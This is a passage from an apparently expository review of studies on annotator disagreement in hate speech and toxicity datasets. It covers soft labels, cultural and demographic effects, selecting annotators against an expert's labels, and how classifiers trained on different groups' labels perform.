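The annotators split two to one on 34% of the comments in MuDAS. A majority label doesn't record those splits, so Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether classifiers do better when they learn from the disagreements. They trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator.

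Soft labels made no clear difference to how well the classifiers predicted the majority label. On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, the average F1 was 0.765 after training on majority labels and 0.774 with either alternative. In all 16 comparisons between an alternative and majority labels, the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

The researchers also measured how closely the predictions matched the annotators' split, using twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst. The average score fell from 0.496 with majority labels to 0.462 with soft labels and 0.447 with separate outputs. But the change was statistically clear in only five of the 16 comparisons, and in one of those the match got worse.

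Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on comments that divided them, but usually made the match worse on unanimous ones. They seem to pull predictions towards the middle. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, a prediction of 65% is closer to their split than one of 95%, but if all three do, 95% is closer. The classifiers did not reliably learn which comments were divisive. The soft-label version of AraBERT predicted a split on 56% of the Egyptian test comments, while the annotators had split on 25%.

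GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers prompted rather than trained, did better when they asked it how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist instead of asking for a yes or no. Its F1 rose from 0.799 to 0.809, and its distance from the annotators' actual split fell from 0.467 to 0.398. Four smaller models built for Arabic were mostly worse at predicting the majority when asked for a vote count.

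A soft label preserves only the views of the people who passed the screening. With three annotators, it can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so it is a very rough estimate of opinion in a country.

### What culture adds to age, gender and ethnicity

Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that recorded both the demographics and the geographic background of their annotators, and found eight, including D3CODE and CREHate. They assigned annotators to cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which draws on the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. Its zones follow values and history more than geography; the Philippines, for example,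 is in the "Latin America" zone.

The researchers then fitted multilevel models like those used to study gender and ethnicity. Adding cultural zone to the recorded demographics significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. On their own, demographics reduced the unexplained variance between annotators by an average of 5.25%, and cultural zone reduced it by 5.08%.

These percentages refer only to differences in how strict annotators are in general, which are one part of the variation in labels. In the basic model for CREHate, the variance is 4.29 for posts, 0.53 for annotators and a fixed 3.29 for the remainder, so annotators account for about 6.5% of the total. Demographics explained 5.6% of the annotator part, or roughly 0.4% of the total. Cultural zone explained 0.4% of the annotator part, or about 0.03% of the total.

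The average for culture also relies heavily on one dataset. In CulturalFrames, cultural zone reduced annotator variance by 18.4%, compared with an average of 3.2% for the other seven datasets. But annotators from each culture rated a different set of images, so a difference between the images could look like a difference between the annotators.

### Where the 10% figure comes from

A single effect for each zone can hide disagreements about particular posts, so Saakyan and colleagues also checked how many individual posts would seem unsafe to one culture and safe to the rest. They divided the map into four quadrants (secular or traditional, survival or self-expression) and counted a quadrant for a post only if at least three annotators from that quadrant had rated it. Those annotators also had to include more than one gender and age group, and more than one ethnicity where the data allowed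 that check.

Suppose *n* annotators from a quadrant rated a post and *k* of them called it unsafe. The method starts by treating every possible share of "unsafe" opinion in the quadrant as equally likely, and then updates on the ratings. This gives a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution for the true share. *H* is the probability that this share is above one half, meaning that most people in the quadrant would call the post unsafe. The score for quadrant *q* is

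*S* = *H* for quadrant *q* × (1 − *H*) for each of the other quadrants.

One comment in *D3CODE* angrily criticised the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators from the traditional, self-expression quadrant called it harmful (*H* = 0.984), but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did (*H* = 0.002). Using just these two quadrants, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. *D3CODE* calls a post "culturally sensitive" if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5, because a dataset built without that quadrant would probably label the post safe.

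By this definition, 10.9% of posts in D3CODE were culturally sensitive, as were 11.1% in CREHate, 13.1% in DICES-990, 13.9% in DIVE and 3.0% in a dataset about the severity of harmful topics. The average over six datasets was 10.5%, though one had only nine usable posts. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the average to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 lowers the average to 0.4%.

Chance can also make a post look culturally sensitive. If half the people in each of two quadrants would call a post unsafe, and three annotators from each quadrant rate it, the calculation would label it culturally sensitive about 22% of the time. If 80% of each quadrant would call it unsafe, the figure is still 11%. Opinion on most real posts is less evenly split than 50/50, so chance probably does not explain the whole 10%, but the method does not include a comparison with random groups like the one Lee and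 colleagues ran.

According to the paper's conclusion, about 10% of *unsafe* items could be missed, but that figure is a share of all posts with enough ratings, safe or unsafe. Leaving out any one group also wouldn't miss all of them. Of the 485 culturally sensitive posts in *D3CODE*, 289 seemed unsafe only to the traditional, survival quadrant, so leaving out that group would risk missing 6.5% of the posts with enough ratings. Another 126 seemed unsafe only to the secular, self-expression quadrant, and leaving out that group would risk missing 2.8%.

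Calling these posts missed harms also assumes that one quadrant's objection should decide the label. A post in CREHate praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of the 15 annotators called it harmful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant. The calculation counts both this post and the criticism of the Catholic Church as potential false negatives. If each quadrant had a veto, a moderator would have to remove both posts, but the calculation doesn't count the false positives that would result from such a rule.

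## Does demographic selection bring labels closer to an expert's?

A dataset builder who doesn't want to decide which group's objections count can use an expert's labels as gold labels and look for annotators who match them. Choosing annotators by gender seems to help little. When researchers tested it on sexist tweets, women and men matched the expert labels about equally often. Politics and attitudes made more difference, partly because some groups flagged fewer tweets, which raises scores on the usual measure of agreement.

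### An experiment with 140 tweets

Hettiachchi and colleagues collected tweets aimed at public figures who were likely to attract sexist abuse. One of the researchers, an expert on anti-discrimination and media law, listed 16 such people, and seven agreed to take part, including authors, journalists and activists. Two other researchers, a woman and a man, each labelled 14,000 tweets. The expert then reviewed their labels, discussed any conflicts with them and settled the final version. They found only 50 hateful tweets and added 90 randomly chosen harmless ones.

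The researchers hired 109 workers on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States, with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. In phase 1, each worker labelled a batch of tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". In phase 2, they labelled a different batch and chose between "not hate speech" and five kinds of hate speech: threats and violent abuse, sexualised abuse, other objectifying speech, other contemptuous speech, and anything else hateful. They then filled in questionnaires on personality, moral identity and sexist attitudes. The researchers asked about gender and politics last, because thinking about their own identity might have changed how workers labelled the tweets.

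The main measure was expert agreement, the share of a worker's labels that match the expert's. The researchers call this "accuracy" but acknowledge that expert labels are not the same as the truth. In phase 2, any of the five hateful categories counted as a match for any hateful tweet. This was lenient, since workers picked the expert's exact category for only 24% of the labels they gave to hateful tweets. Workers also didn't agree much with each other, with an alpha of about 0.15 in phase 1 and 0.16 in phase 2.

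### Gender, politics and attitudes

In phase 1, men agreed with the expert on 65.1% of tweets and women on 63.1%. In phase 2, women agreed slightly more often than men, at 60.0% and 57.9%. Neither difference was significant, which fits the finding by Wojatzki and colleagues that women and men judge extreme misogyny alike.

The phase 1 gap of two percentage points is small compared with the spread among workers of the same gender. The standard deviation was 13.6 points for men and 15.2 for women, so the gap is about 0.14 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen man agreed with the expert more than a randomly chosen woman did.

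Workers' political leaning mattered more. In phase 1, left-leaning workers agreed with the expert on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrist workers on 57.5%. In phase 2, the figures were 68.7%, 53.6% and 52.5%. The left-leaning workers' lead over each of the other groups was significant in both phases.

Workers also agreed less with the expert if they scored high on the questionnaire's measure of benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection. The correlation was −0.45 in phase 1 and −0.36 in phase 2. Workers who scored high on moral integrity, the wish to act in line with one's principles, also agreed less (−0.48 and −0.55).

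The table puts these results on one scale by showing how often the first worker in each pair would agree with the expert more than the second worker would.

| Pair of workers | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A man and a woman | 54% | 47% |
| A left-leaning and a right-leaning worker | 65% | 74% |
| The less and the more benevolently sexist of two workers | 65% | 62% |
| The lower and the higher scorer on moral integrity | 67% | 69% |

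All these percentages assume that the scores follow a bell curve, but the researchers' tests showed that they did not. The percentages are still good enough to show that gender is about as useful a guide as a coin toss, and that the other traits are better guides but far from reliable.

Keeping only women would have lowered average agreement by about one point in phase 1 and raised it by about one point in phase 2. Keeping only left-leaning workers would have raised it by six points in phase 1 and ten in phase 2, but would have removed 70 of the 109 workers. Yet Wang and colleagues found in their survey that dataset builders report annotators' gender far more often than their politics.

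The phase 1 results, from 65 men and 44 women, are compatible with anything from a lead of about four points for women to a lead of about eight points for men, so they do not rule out an effect of gender.

### Always answering "not hateful"

Since 90 of the 140 tweets were harmless, someone who answered "not hateful" every time would agree with the expert on about 64% of them. That is also roughly the workers' average in phase 1. The paper's counts of individual labels allow a more exact comparison:

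| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets flagged | 279 of 556 (50%) | 401 of 535 (75%) |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 268 of 970 (28%) | 495 of 991 (50%) |
| Workers' agreement with the expert | 64.3% | 58.8% |
| Agreement from always answering "not hateful" | 63.6% | 64.9% |

The workers did barely better in phase 1 than the trivial strategy of never flagging anything, and six points worse in phase 2. That strategy catches no hate speech, but the workers clearly could tell the tweets apart to some extent, because they flagged hateful tweets much more often than harmless ones.

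The trouble comes from the mix of tweets. With 36% hateful and 64% harmless,

agreement = 0.36 × share of hateful tweets flagged + 0.64 × share of harmless tweets left alone.

Suppose a worker flags ten more tweets in every hundred, chosen at random. On average, 3.6 of the new flags will be right and 6.4 wrong, so the worker's agreement with the expert falls by 2.8 points. If two workers are equally good at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones, the one who flags less can therefore easily score higher, and a dataset builder who selects for agreement will tend to choose that worker.

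The same equation can give an estimate of each group's two kinds of error from its agreement and the share of tweets it flagged, both of which the paper reports. This assumes that all groups saw about the same mix of tweets.

| Group | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Men, phase 1 | 45% | 23% |
| Women, phase 1 | 58% | 34% |
| Left-leaning, phase 1 | 49% | 17% |
| Right-leaning, phase 1 | 56% | 33% |
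| Left-leaning, phase 2 | 70% | 32% |
| Right-leaning, phase 2 | 81% | 61% |

Women and men had nearly equal agreement scores in phase 1, but their labels were quite different. Women caught more of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones, and these differences almost cancelled out in the scores. On a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, women would have scored about 62% and men about 61%, whereas men scored slightly higher in phase 1. Recruiting only women would have produced noticeably different data with almost the same agreement score.

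Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels more often than right-leaning workers did because they flagged fewer harmless tweets. They also flagged fewer hateful tweets, so a dataset builder who selected them for their agreement would have had more false negatives. But they were better at separating hateful tweets from harmless ones, so their lead did not come only from flagging less. In phase 2, they flagged hateful tweets 38 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 20 points for right-leaning workers.

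How much each kind of error matters depends on what the labels are for. In the original collection, only 50 of 14,000 tweets were hateful, so never flagging anything would have given 99.6% agreement. Workers with the phase 1 error rates would have caught about 25 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 3,850 harmless ones. A company that removes every flagged tweet would care a lot about those 3,850, while a researcher looking for rare examples of abuse might accept them.

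The tendency to flag may also explain the odd result that workers who scored high on moral integrity agreed less with the expert. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching an expert requires workers to suppress their own values, which is harder for people who insist on acting on them. But these workers also flagged more tweets (a correlation of 0.61 in phase 2), and that alone would tend to lower their agreement. The other half of the questionnaire fits this explanation too, since workers who identified more closely with moral values flagged fewer tweets (a correlation of −0.36 in phase 2) and agreed more with the expert.

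The researchers conclude that their findings can help builders pre-select workers or assign tasks to get labels closer to an expert's. They advise against selecting by demographics without evidence, and their results on gender support this advice. They recommend "informed pre-selection" together with recruiting a diverse crowd. But informed pre-selection has a weakness if it relies on an agreement score that workers can raise by flagging less.

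### What workers told the interviewers

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers, six men and three women, for about 45 minutes each. The workers shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled.

All nine workers used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money, and most put the task's instructions above their own opinions. The people who post tasks can reject work and refuse to pay for it. One worker said "being subjective is a big no-no" for that reason. Another said they would use their own idea of hate speech if a task only asked them to label it, but would follow a definition if the task gave one.

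There were exceptions. One experienced worker thought the client was paying partly for their own experience, and felt secure enough on the platform to take a stand. Another sometimes put personal values first, despite getting into trouble for it. Several mentioned free speech or American law, and one had learned from earlier tasks to expect "true" hate speech to include a call to violence. One admitted their answers could depend on their mood that day.

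All nine found it hard to judge tweets without the surrounding conversation. One rarely used social media and thought they might be missing something, so they looked up unfamiliar terms on Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Checking a person's gender would not reveal that kind of knowledge gap.

These accounts suggest that demographics predict labels poorly partly because many workers try to work out what the client wants and rely on their own views only when the instructions don't cover a case. Nine people are a small sample, though, and workers talking to a researcher may exaggerate how faithfully they follow instructions. Their comments on free speech also don't explain the results of the main experiment. If American attitudes to free speech had dominated, the workers should have flagged fewer tweets than the expert, but in phase 2 they flagged 59% and the expert flagged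 35%.

### Selecting by attitudes

If beliefs predict labels better than demographics do, a builder could screen applicants with an attitude questionnaire. In *A Mixed-Method Design Approach for Empirically Based Selection of Unbiased Data Annotators*, Thakur, Caspersen and colleagues (2021) tested that idea on tweets about Brexit. They hired over 100 workers from 26 countries to label 250 tweets and compared their labels with a Brexit expert's. The workers answered four yes-or-no questions about each tweet: whether it was inflammatory, whether it complained about a characteristic of another group, whether it advocated something such as violence or a specific policy, and whether it used a propaganda device.

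The researchers measured agreement with the expert using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for answers unrelated to the expert's and −1 for consistently opposite answers. By convention, someone who always gives the same answer, such as never flagging anything, also scores 0. The pooled labels in the experiment on sexist tweets scored 0.23 in phase 1 and 0.24 in phase 2. The workers' ability to tell hateful from harmless tweets therefore hardly changed between the phases, although their raw agreement fell by more than five points.

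Thakur and colleagues split the annotators at the median score on a scale of racist attitudes. Those with lower scores agreed more with the expert on three of the four questions, but the difference was not significant on the fourth, whether a tweet was inflammatory. Annotators with more progressive moral views agreed more with the expert on all four. Of all the recorded traits, a moral concern with purity and sanctity was the best indicator of agreement, and place of residence was the worst.

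A test of knowledge made no difference, but it covered the history of inflammatory speech and the American civil rights movement, while the tweets were about Brexit. The result is therefore little evidence of whether annotators who knew British politics well would have done better.

The comparison by racist attitudes covers only 49 annotators, so the exact ranking of traits is uncertain. The researchers also did not use the scales to select new workers and then check whether those workers' labels were closer to the expert's. In a real screening, applicants might guess which answers would get them selected, and the dataset's builder could not easily check whether the answers were honest.

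The researchers call the annotators they would select "unbiased", but they show only that these annotators' labels resemble those of one expert. That expert had spent a lot of time in Britain but was not a British citizen, which the researchers thought helped make the expert impartial. A different expert might have agreed more with different people. Selecting annotators by their attitudes could then mean hiring people who share the expert's politics.

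### Testing people on the task itself

A screening test measures how someone labels, so researchers don't have to guess from the person's identity or beliefs. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used one for German TikTok comments that might be hostile to immigrants. Eight workers took a test of 50 comments, and the researchers kept six. Of the other two, one failed the attention checks, and one passed them but agreed very little with the other workers about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13).

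The six remaining workers were four women and two men. An outside expert later labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers, and matched their majority label on 88.3%. Always answering "not anti-immigrant" would have matched the expert on 70%, so the workers' result is much better than the one for sexist tweets. The expert agreed with the workers on 96.3% of the comments where they were unanimous and with their majority on 71.8% of those where they were split.

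Screening probably explains only part of the agreement with the expert. The researchers removed just two people, and they did not have the expert check an unscreened group. Majority voting also helped, since on average only about 85% of the individual workers gave the same label as the expert. Workers who passed the test still differed widely. In the main round, one labelled 37% of comments as anti-immigrant, while three others labelled about 17% that way. Hakimi and colleagues did not screen for political leaning, which they list as a limitation.

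Their test also compared workers with each other, so it could remove someone the expert would have agreed with if the other workers shared a mistake. A builder who wants expert agreement can test for it directly by having an expert judge the applicants. *CrowdCounter* (2024) did this for a related job, writing replies to hate speech. An expert assessed each applicant's replies to ten posts and accepted those who wrote at least eight good ones. Only 91 of 194 applicants were accepted, so this kind of selection can turn away more than half.

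A labelling test also has to be fairly long. In the experiment on sexist tweets, the published counts work out to 14 labels per worker in each phase. If all workers had been equally likely (64%) to match the expert on any tweet, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The actual standard deviation in phase 1 was about 14 points, so a builder who hired the top scorers would mostly have been hiring lucky workers. With 50 tweets per worker, the standard deviation due to luck would fall to about 7 points.

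If the test has the same mix of tweets as that experiment, an annotator who never flags anything would reach a pass mark of 60%. Separate pass marks for hateful and harmless posts would prevent this.

### Do clearer instructions work better?

In phase 1 of the experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, women flagged 42.4% of tweets and men 31.4%, a significant difference. In phase 2, where workers had definitions and examples of each kind of hate speech, the difference was not significant. These results alone do not show that clear definitions made women and men label more alike.

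The experiment can't establish that the guidance narrowed the gap. Workers always did phase 2 second, so by then they had practised and may have been tired, and they were labelling different tweets. A result that is significant in one phase but not in the other also doesn't prove that the gap shrank, which would need its own test. It is also unclear how much the guidance changed between phases, because the paper says in one place that every available category came with a description and two examples, and in another that phase 1 lacked specific guidelines and examples.

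The answer buttons also changed. In phase 1, one of the two buttons meant "hateful", and in phase 2, five of the six did. Someone clicking at random would have flagged 50% of tweets in phase 1 and 83% in phase 2.

Such details can matter even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task with the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. In one version, annotators judged hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and they called 26.8% of the tweets hate speech. In another, they judged all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language, and the share was 33.5%. This difference of nearly seven points came only from the layout and order of the questions, and it is more than half the size of the gap between women and men in phase 1.

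The change between the phases, whatever its cause, did not bring the labels much closer to the expert's. In phase 2, the share of hateful tweets that workers caught rose by 25 percentage points, but the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged also rose, by 22 points. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite the 25-point gain as a sign that clear instructions help, but the rise in false flags makes it much less impressive.

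A short definition may also change people's answers without making them agree more. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Those shown Twitter's definition of hateful conduct wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those shown no definition. Agreement within the groups was very low (alpha between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the question), and the definition did not consistently raise it.

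Long, detailed guidelines have a better record, as the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. The researchers put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting the mix to increase disagreement, and used only posts that had divided earlier annotators. The annotators with detailed guidelines still gave the same answer about 94% of the time, so any difference between women and men must have been small. The experiment did not compare their labels with an expert's, but people who agree that closely when applying a written rule are probably applying it much as intended.

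Builders can also break a hard question into easier ones. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten workers whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and got a kappa of only 0.175 despite written guidelines. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. With the same guidelines, a new group reached an alpha of 0.49 in the pilot and 0.43 in the main round. Some of the improvement may come from the new workers, who had passed the screening test. Still, one advantage of better questions over selecting by gender is that nobody loses the work because of who they are.

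### Who counts as an expert?

All these comparisons depend on who counts as an expert, and dataset builders define the term differently. For the sexist tweets, the expert was a legal scholar working with two fellow researchers. The seven public figures who received the tweets did not provide the gold labels, although they might reasonably claim to be experts on abuse aimed at them.

In 2016, Zeerak Talat, then publishing as Waseem, had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets as experts, on the assumption that they knew the subject better than crowd workers did. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, Talat found that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than the experts, even when both had been trained. If that is generally true, selecting crowd workers whose labels match experts' will usually mean selecting those who flag less.

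Classifiers trained on activists' labels can still show racial disparities. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets and ran it on tweets in language associated with Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on the activists' labels classified 2.3% of the tweets in Black-associated language as sexist, compared with 1.2% of those in white-associated language. For one of the crowd-labelled datasets, the shares classified as hate speech were 4.9% and 1.9%, and for another they were 11.1% and 6.1%. The relative disparity was therefore about the same for the activists' dataset as for the crowd-labelled ones. Davidson and colleagues agree that working with experts is worthwhile, but conclude that activists may be prone to similar biases.

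The evidence is indirect and doesn't show that the activists themselves were biased. Nobody had checked which of the new tweets were sexist, so some of the disparity could reflect a real difference in what people wrote. When the researchers looked only at tweets containing one common sexist insult, the classifier flagged 35% of those in language associated with Black Americans and 29% of the others, a much smaller relative gap. The way the original tweets were collected could also have taught the classifier to associate certain words with sexism, whoever labelled the tweets. The finding is still a good reason to check expert labels for bias.

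Experts also disagree with each other. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset about misogyny, between two and four experts labelled each of 450 posts. At least one expert labelled the post hate speech in 288 cases, and all of them did in 172. For the 116 posts on which they split, about a quarter of the total, the label would depend on which expert a builder asked. Ross and colleagues, who knew the published definitions of hate speech well, labelled 541 tweets themselves and reached an alpha of only 0.38.

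Experts can disagree even when they apply a legal standard. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts, one of them a doctoral candidate in criminal law, judged which posts could lead to prosecution. They disagreed about whether a post might incite violence and where defamation ends and hate speech begins. One tweet seemed prosecutable only to the expert who considered when it was written and connected it to the US-Mexico border wall.

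Some researchers argue that the relevant experts are people who have lived through what a post is about. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which annotators with experience of the subject read posts differently from graduate students. This supports using in-group annotators, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable experts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* starts from the hypothesis that members of a targeted community will often disagree with each other about posts containing slurs, and objects to simply comparing in-group with out-group annotators.

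Lived experience should matter most when it changes what a person understands a post to mean. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 such posts. They contain no slurs or open threats, and the researchers chose them because someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret them differently, not just be more sensitive to them. One group of annotators reflects on their own experience before labelling, and the other is asked about their background only afterwards. If an expert misses the meaning of a post like these, scoring annotators against the expert's label would penalize an annotator who understood the post and disagreed.

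## Does a classifier trained on one group's labels treat people more fairly?

Annotators who understand a post better than the expert does can help users only if a classifier learns from their labels. Since 2017, researchers have compared otherwise identical classifiers trained on different groups' labels. The choice of group changed which posts the classifiers got wrong, but no group's labels produced a classifier that was better for everyone. Training on a group's own labels was also not always the best way to predict that group's judgements. These experiments mostly concern two of the four senses of fairness, equal error rates and agreement with the people targeted.

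### Training on men's labels and on women's

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowd workers. They kept the comments that both men and women had rated. For each comment, they drew ten of the men's ratings at random and averaged them, then did the same for the women's ratings and for a balanced mix. They repeated this ten times to train 30 classifiers. The classifiers, simple by today's standards, gave each word and pair of words a weight and added up the weights.

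The researchers then tested every classifier on new comments against men's labels, women's labels and mixed labels. This shows whether training on women's labels makes a classifier better at predicting women's judgements in particular. The table gives the true positive rate, the share of the comments counted as toxic that the classifier caught.

| Classifier trained on | Toxic by men's labels | Toxic by women's labels |
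|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 46% caught | 42% caught |
| Women's labels | 47% caught | 43% caught |

Training a classifier on women's labels instead of men's raised its true positive rate by one percentage point, whichever group's labels it was tested against. Testing against women's labels instead of men's lowered the rate by four points. Both kinds of classifier therefore matched women's judgements less well than men's, and training on women's labels did almost nothing to fix that.

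Binns and colleagues describe the problem as more false positives, but they measured more false negatives. The classifiers missed 57–58% of the comments that women collectively found toxic, compared with 53–54% for men, and were about equally good for both groups at leaving acceptable comments alone. A moderator who believed there were too many false positives would make the classifier more lenient, and it would then miss even more of what women find toxic.

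The gap may have more to do with the number of women than with their views. Only 29% of the workers said they were women, while 56% said they were men. The researchers drew ratings with replacement, so one person's rating could count several times. For a comment rated by six men and three women, ten draws from each group would include about five different men on average, but at most three women. An average based on three people varies more by chance than one based on five, and a classifier can't predict that variation.

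This could also explain why classifiers trained on the mixed labels had a higher true positive rate on all three test sets. If half the draws came from each gender, the mixed label for the same comment would be based on about six different people. The advantage of mixed training might then come from having more annotators per comment, whatever their gender.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh removed this imbalance in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020). They used personal-attack labels from the same Wikipedia project and kept only comments labelled by at least six men and six women. They then trained 20 classifiers per group using DistilBERT, a small language model. Women's judgements were no longer harder to predict. The classifiers trained on men's labels had an average F1 of 0.850 when tested against men's labels and 0.855 against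 women's, while those trained on women's labels had 0.846 and 0.859. The two kinds of classifier did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). The researchers think the result differs from the earlier one because the labelling task was different, but the equal numbers of annotators could also be the reason.

Three other traits made a significant difference: first language, age and education. Classifiers trained on native English speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels with an F1 of 0.818, compared with 0.786 for classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels. Similarly, classifiers trained on the labels of people with no more than a high school education predicted more educated people's labels better (0.861) than classifiers trained on the more educated group's own labels (0.830). In both cases, the classifiers with the higher F1 caught more of the attacks. Some groups'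 labels may be easier to learn from, and someone building a classifier to predict one group's judgements can't assume that the group's own labels will work best.

Mixed training also performed less consistently here than in the 2017 experiment. It gave the highest F1 on all three test sets when the researchers grouped annotators by gender, but it did worse on all three than training on labels from native speakers or from the less educated group.

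### Three pools label the same comments

The Wikipedia comments were not chosen for being about women, so those experiments provide little evidence about in-group annotators. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested in-group labels directly in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments on news articles. A third of their sample mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither group.

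Three pools of annotators labelled all the comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third, the control pool, was neither. All the annotators lived in the United States, were aged 18 to 35, and had scored at least 75% on a 50-question screening test. The researchers left ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the test so that applicants wouldn't learn a "correct" answer to them. Anyone who was both African American and LGBTQ joined only one pool. Each comment got five labels from each pool, or 15 in all, for a total of 382,500 labels.

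Annotators rated toxicity on a four-point scale from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"), with 0 for "unsure". They also judged whether each comment contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. The table shows each in-group pool's odds of choosing a harsher rating relative to the control pool's, where 1 means no difference. The last column shows how often a pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point.

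| Rating | African American pool | LGBTQ pool | Comments with a gap of one point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 | 12.4% and 12.5% |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 | 5.7% and 6.2% |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 | 8.5% and 8.5% |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.8% and 0.8% |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.5% and 0.4% |

These differences are mostly tiny. If the control pool called 30% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would mean the LGBTQ pool called about 31% toxic. The ratios are largest for threats, but the pools rarely disagreed strongly about those.

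Some of the tests probably also overstate statistical significance. Goyal and colleagues list comment and annotator IDs among their model's inputs, but the model has only three degrees of freedom, far too few to estimate a separate effect for each comment or person. It therefore seems to treat the labels as nearly independent. One of the analyses by Mohammadi and colleagues has the same problem.

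The average differences are small partly because disagreements went both ways. For instance, four of the five control annotators called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Another comment complained that a news story hadn't mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators called it toxic, but no control annotator did. A classifier trained only on the control annotators' labels could learn to flag the first comment, which would be a false positive according to the LGBTQ annotators, and miss the second, which would be a false negative according to the African American annotators.

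Those examples come from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they are not typical. Chance also accounts for some of the 12% of comments with a large gap in toxicity ratings. If every annotator were equally likely to call a comment toxic or not toxic, two pools of five would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. If the chance of a toxic rating were one in five, the figure would be 4%. Most of the comments probably did not divide annotators evenly, so chance is unlikely to explain all the large gaps. However, the researchers did not compare the pools with random groups of annotators.

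Comments that mentioned one of the two groups made up 71% of those with large gaps and about 49% of those with no gap. Goyal and colleagues conclude that builders should use in-group annotators for comments about identity. This is reasonable, but comments about race and sexuality may also divide people within each pool, which would produce more large gaps even if the pools had the same views.

### Which pool produced the best classifier?

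The researchers trained one classifier on each pool's labels, using BERT, a language model widely used for this kind of work at the time. Each classifier learned to predict soft labels, meaning the share of the pool's five annotators who called a comment toxic.

The researchers measured performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores the toxic comment higher has an AUC of 1. The researchers also tested Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier.

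| Classifier | Artificial comments | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ model | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American model | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

Of the three models, the LGBTQ model did best on the artificial comments and on HateCheck, a set of short posts written to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. But it did worst on real news comments, where the African American model did best.

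Goyal and colleagues credit in-group annotators for the fact that the LGBTQ model is sometimes competitive with Perspective, which had far more training data. But the control model also beat Perspective on HateCheck, by 0.746 to 0.664, so in-group annotators weren't necessary for that. The better comparison is between the LGBTQ and control models, which were trained on the same comments with the same number of labels. The LGBTQ model scored 0.046 higher than the control model on HateCheck and 0.034 lower on Civil Comments. With only one classifier per pool, it's hard to tell how much of either gap comes from the annotators and how much from randomness in training.

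None of the three tests used gold labels from the pools. A low score on Civil Comments means the LGBTQ model disagreed with the general crowd that labelled that test set. LGBTQ users might still prefer its decisions, as the researchers acknowledge when they ask who gets to decide which toxicity model is best.

### Harmless posts that name a group

A classifier can have a high AUC overall and still treat one group badly. If most of its training comments with the word "gay" are hostile, it may learn that the word is a sign of toxicity and flag comments in which people describe themselves as gay.

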